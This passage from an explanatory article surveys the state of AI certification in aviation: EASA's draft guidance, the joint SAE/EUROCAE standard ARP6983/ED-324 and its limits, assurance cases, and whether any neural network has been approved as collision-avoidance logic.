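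EASA published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The additions include reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The draft also splits the objective about new inputs into two parts, one to meet before testing and one after. Christensen and colleagues expect safety nets to satisfy the second part, but concede that statistical theory still gives limits too loose to satisfy the first when networks are large.

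Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The comment period ended in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses by 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA also plans a second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation.

### The joint standard and its limits

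SAE International and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a common standard, now named ARP6983 and ED-324 but called AS6983 in earlier papers. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. At that time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026.

According to the slides from August 2025, the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning that ends before deployment. It would therefore cover a network that imitates a score table but not one that continues to learn in flight, which is the use for which Mell and colleagues' guarantee is most valuable. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

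The first issue also applies only up to development assurance level C. These levels run from E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory from ACAS X could be catastrophic. If the safety assessment for a collision avoidance system requires level A or B, its developers can't use the first issue for the network, however complete their proof is.

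Applicants could still try to make the safety case directly to the authorities. For their hybrid system, Damour and colleagues drafted a 120-element assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) presents reusable patterns for such arguments, based on the draft standard. Both papers show what an application might contain, but neither reports an approval.

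### Whether any learned logic has approval

Bianco, a journalist who covers air traffic control, argues in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved an "AI-augmented" collision avoidance system, ACAS X, years ago. Whether ACAS X counts as AI depends on the definition, but its logic isn't learned from examples. Katz and colleagues explain that its scores come from dynamic programming.

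As of October 2026, no authority appears to have approved a neural network as collision avoidance logic. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes AI in commercial aviation as still confined to decision support. In July 2026, the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report on how to assure the safety of a system that uses machine learning to align an aircraft with the runway at level A, the most demanding level.
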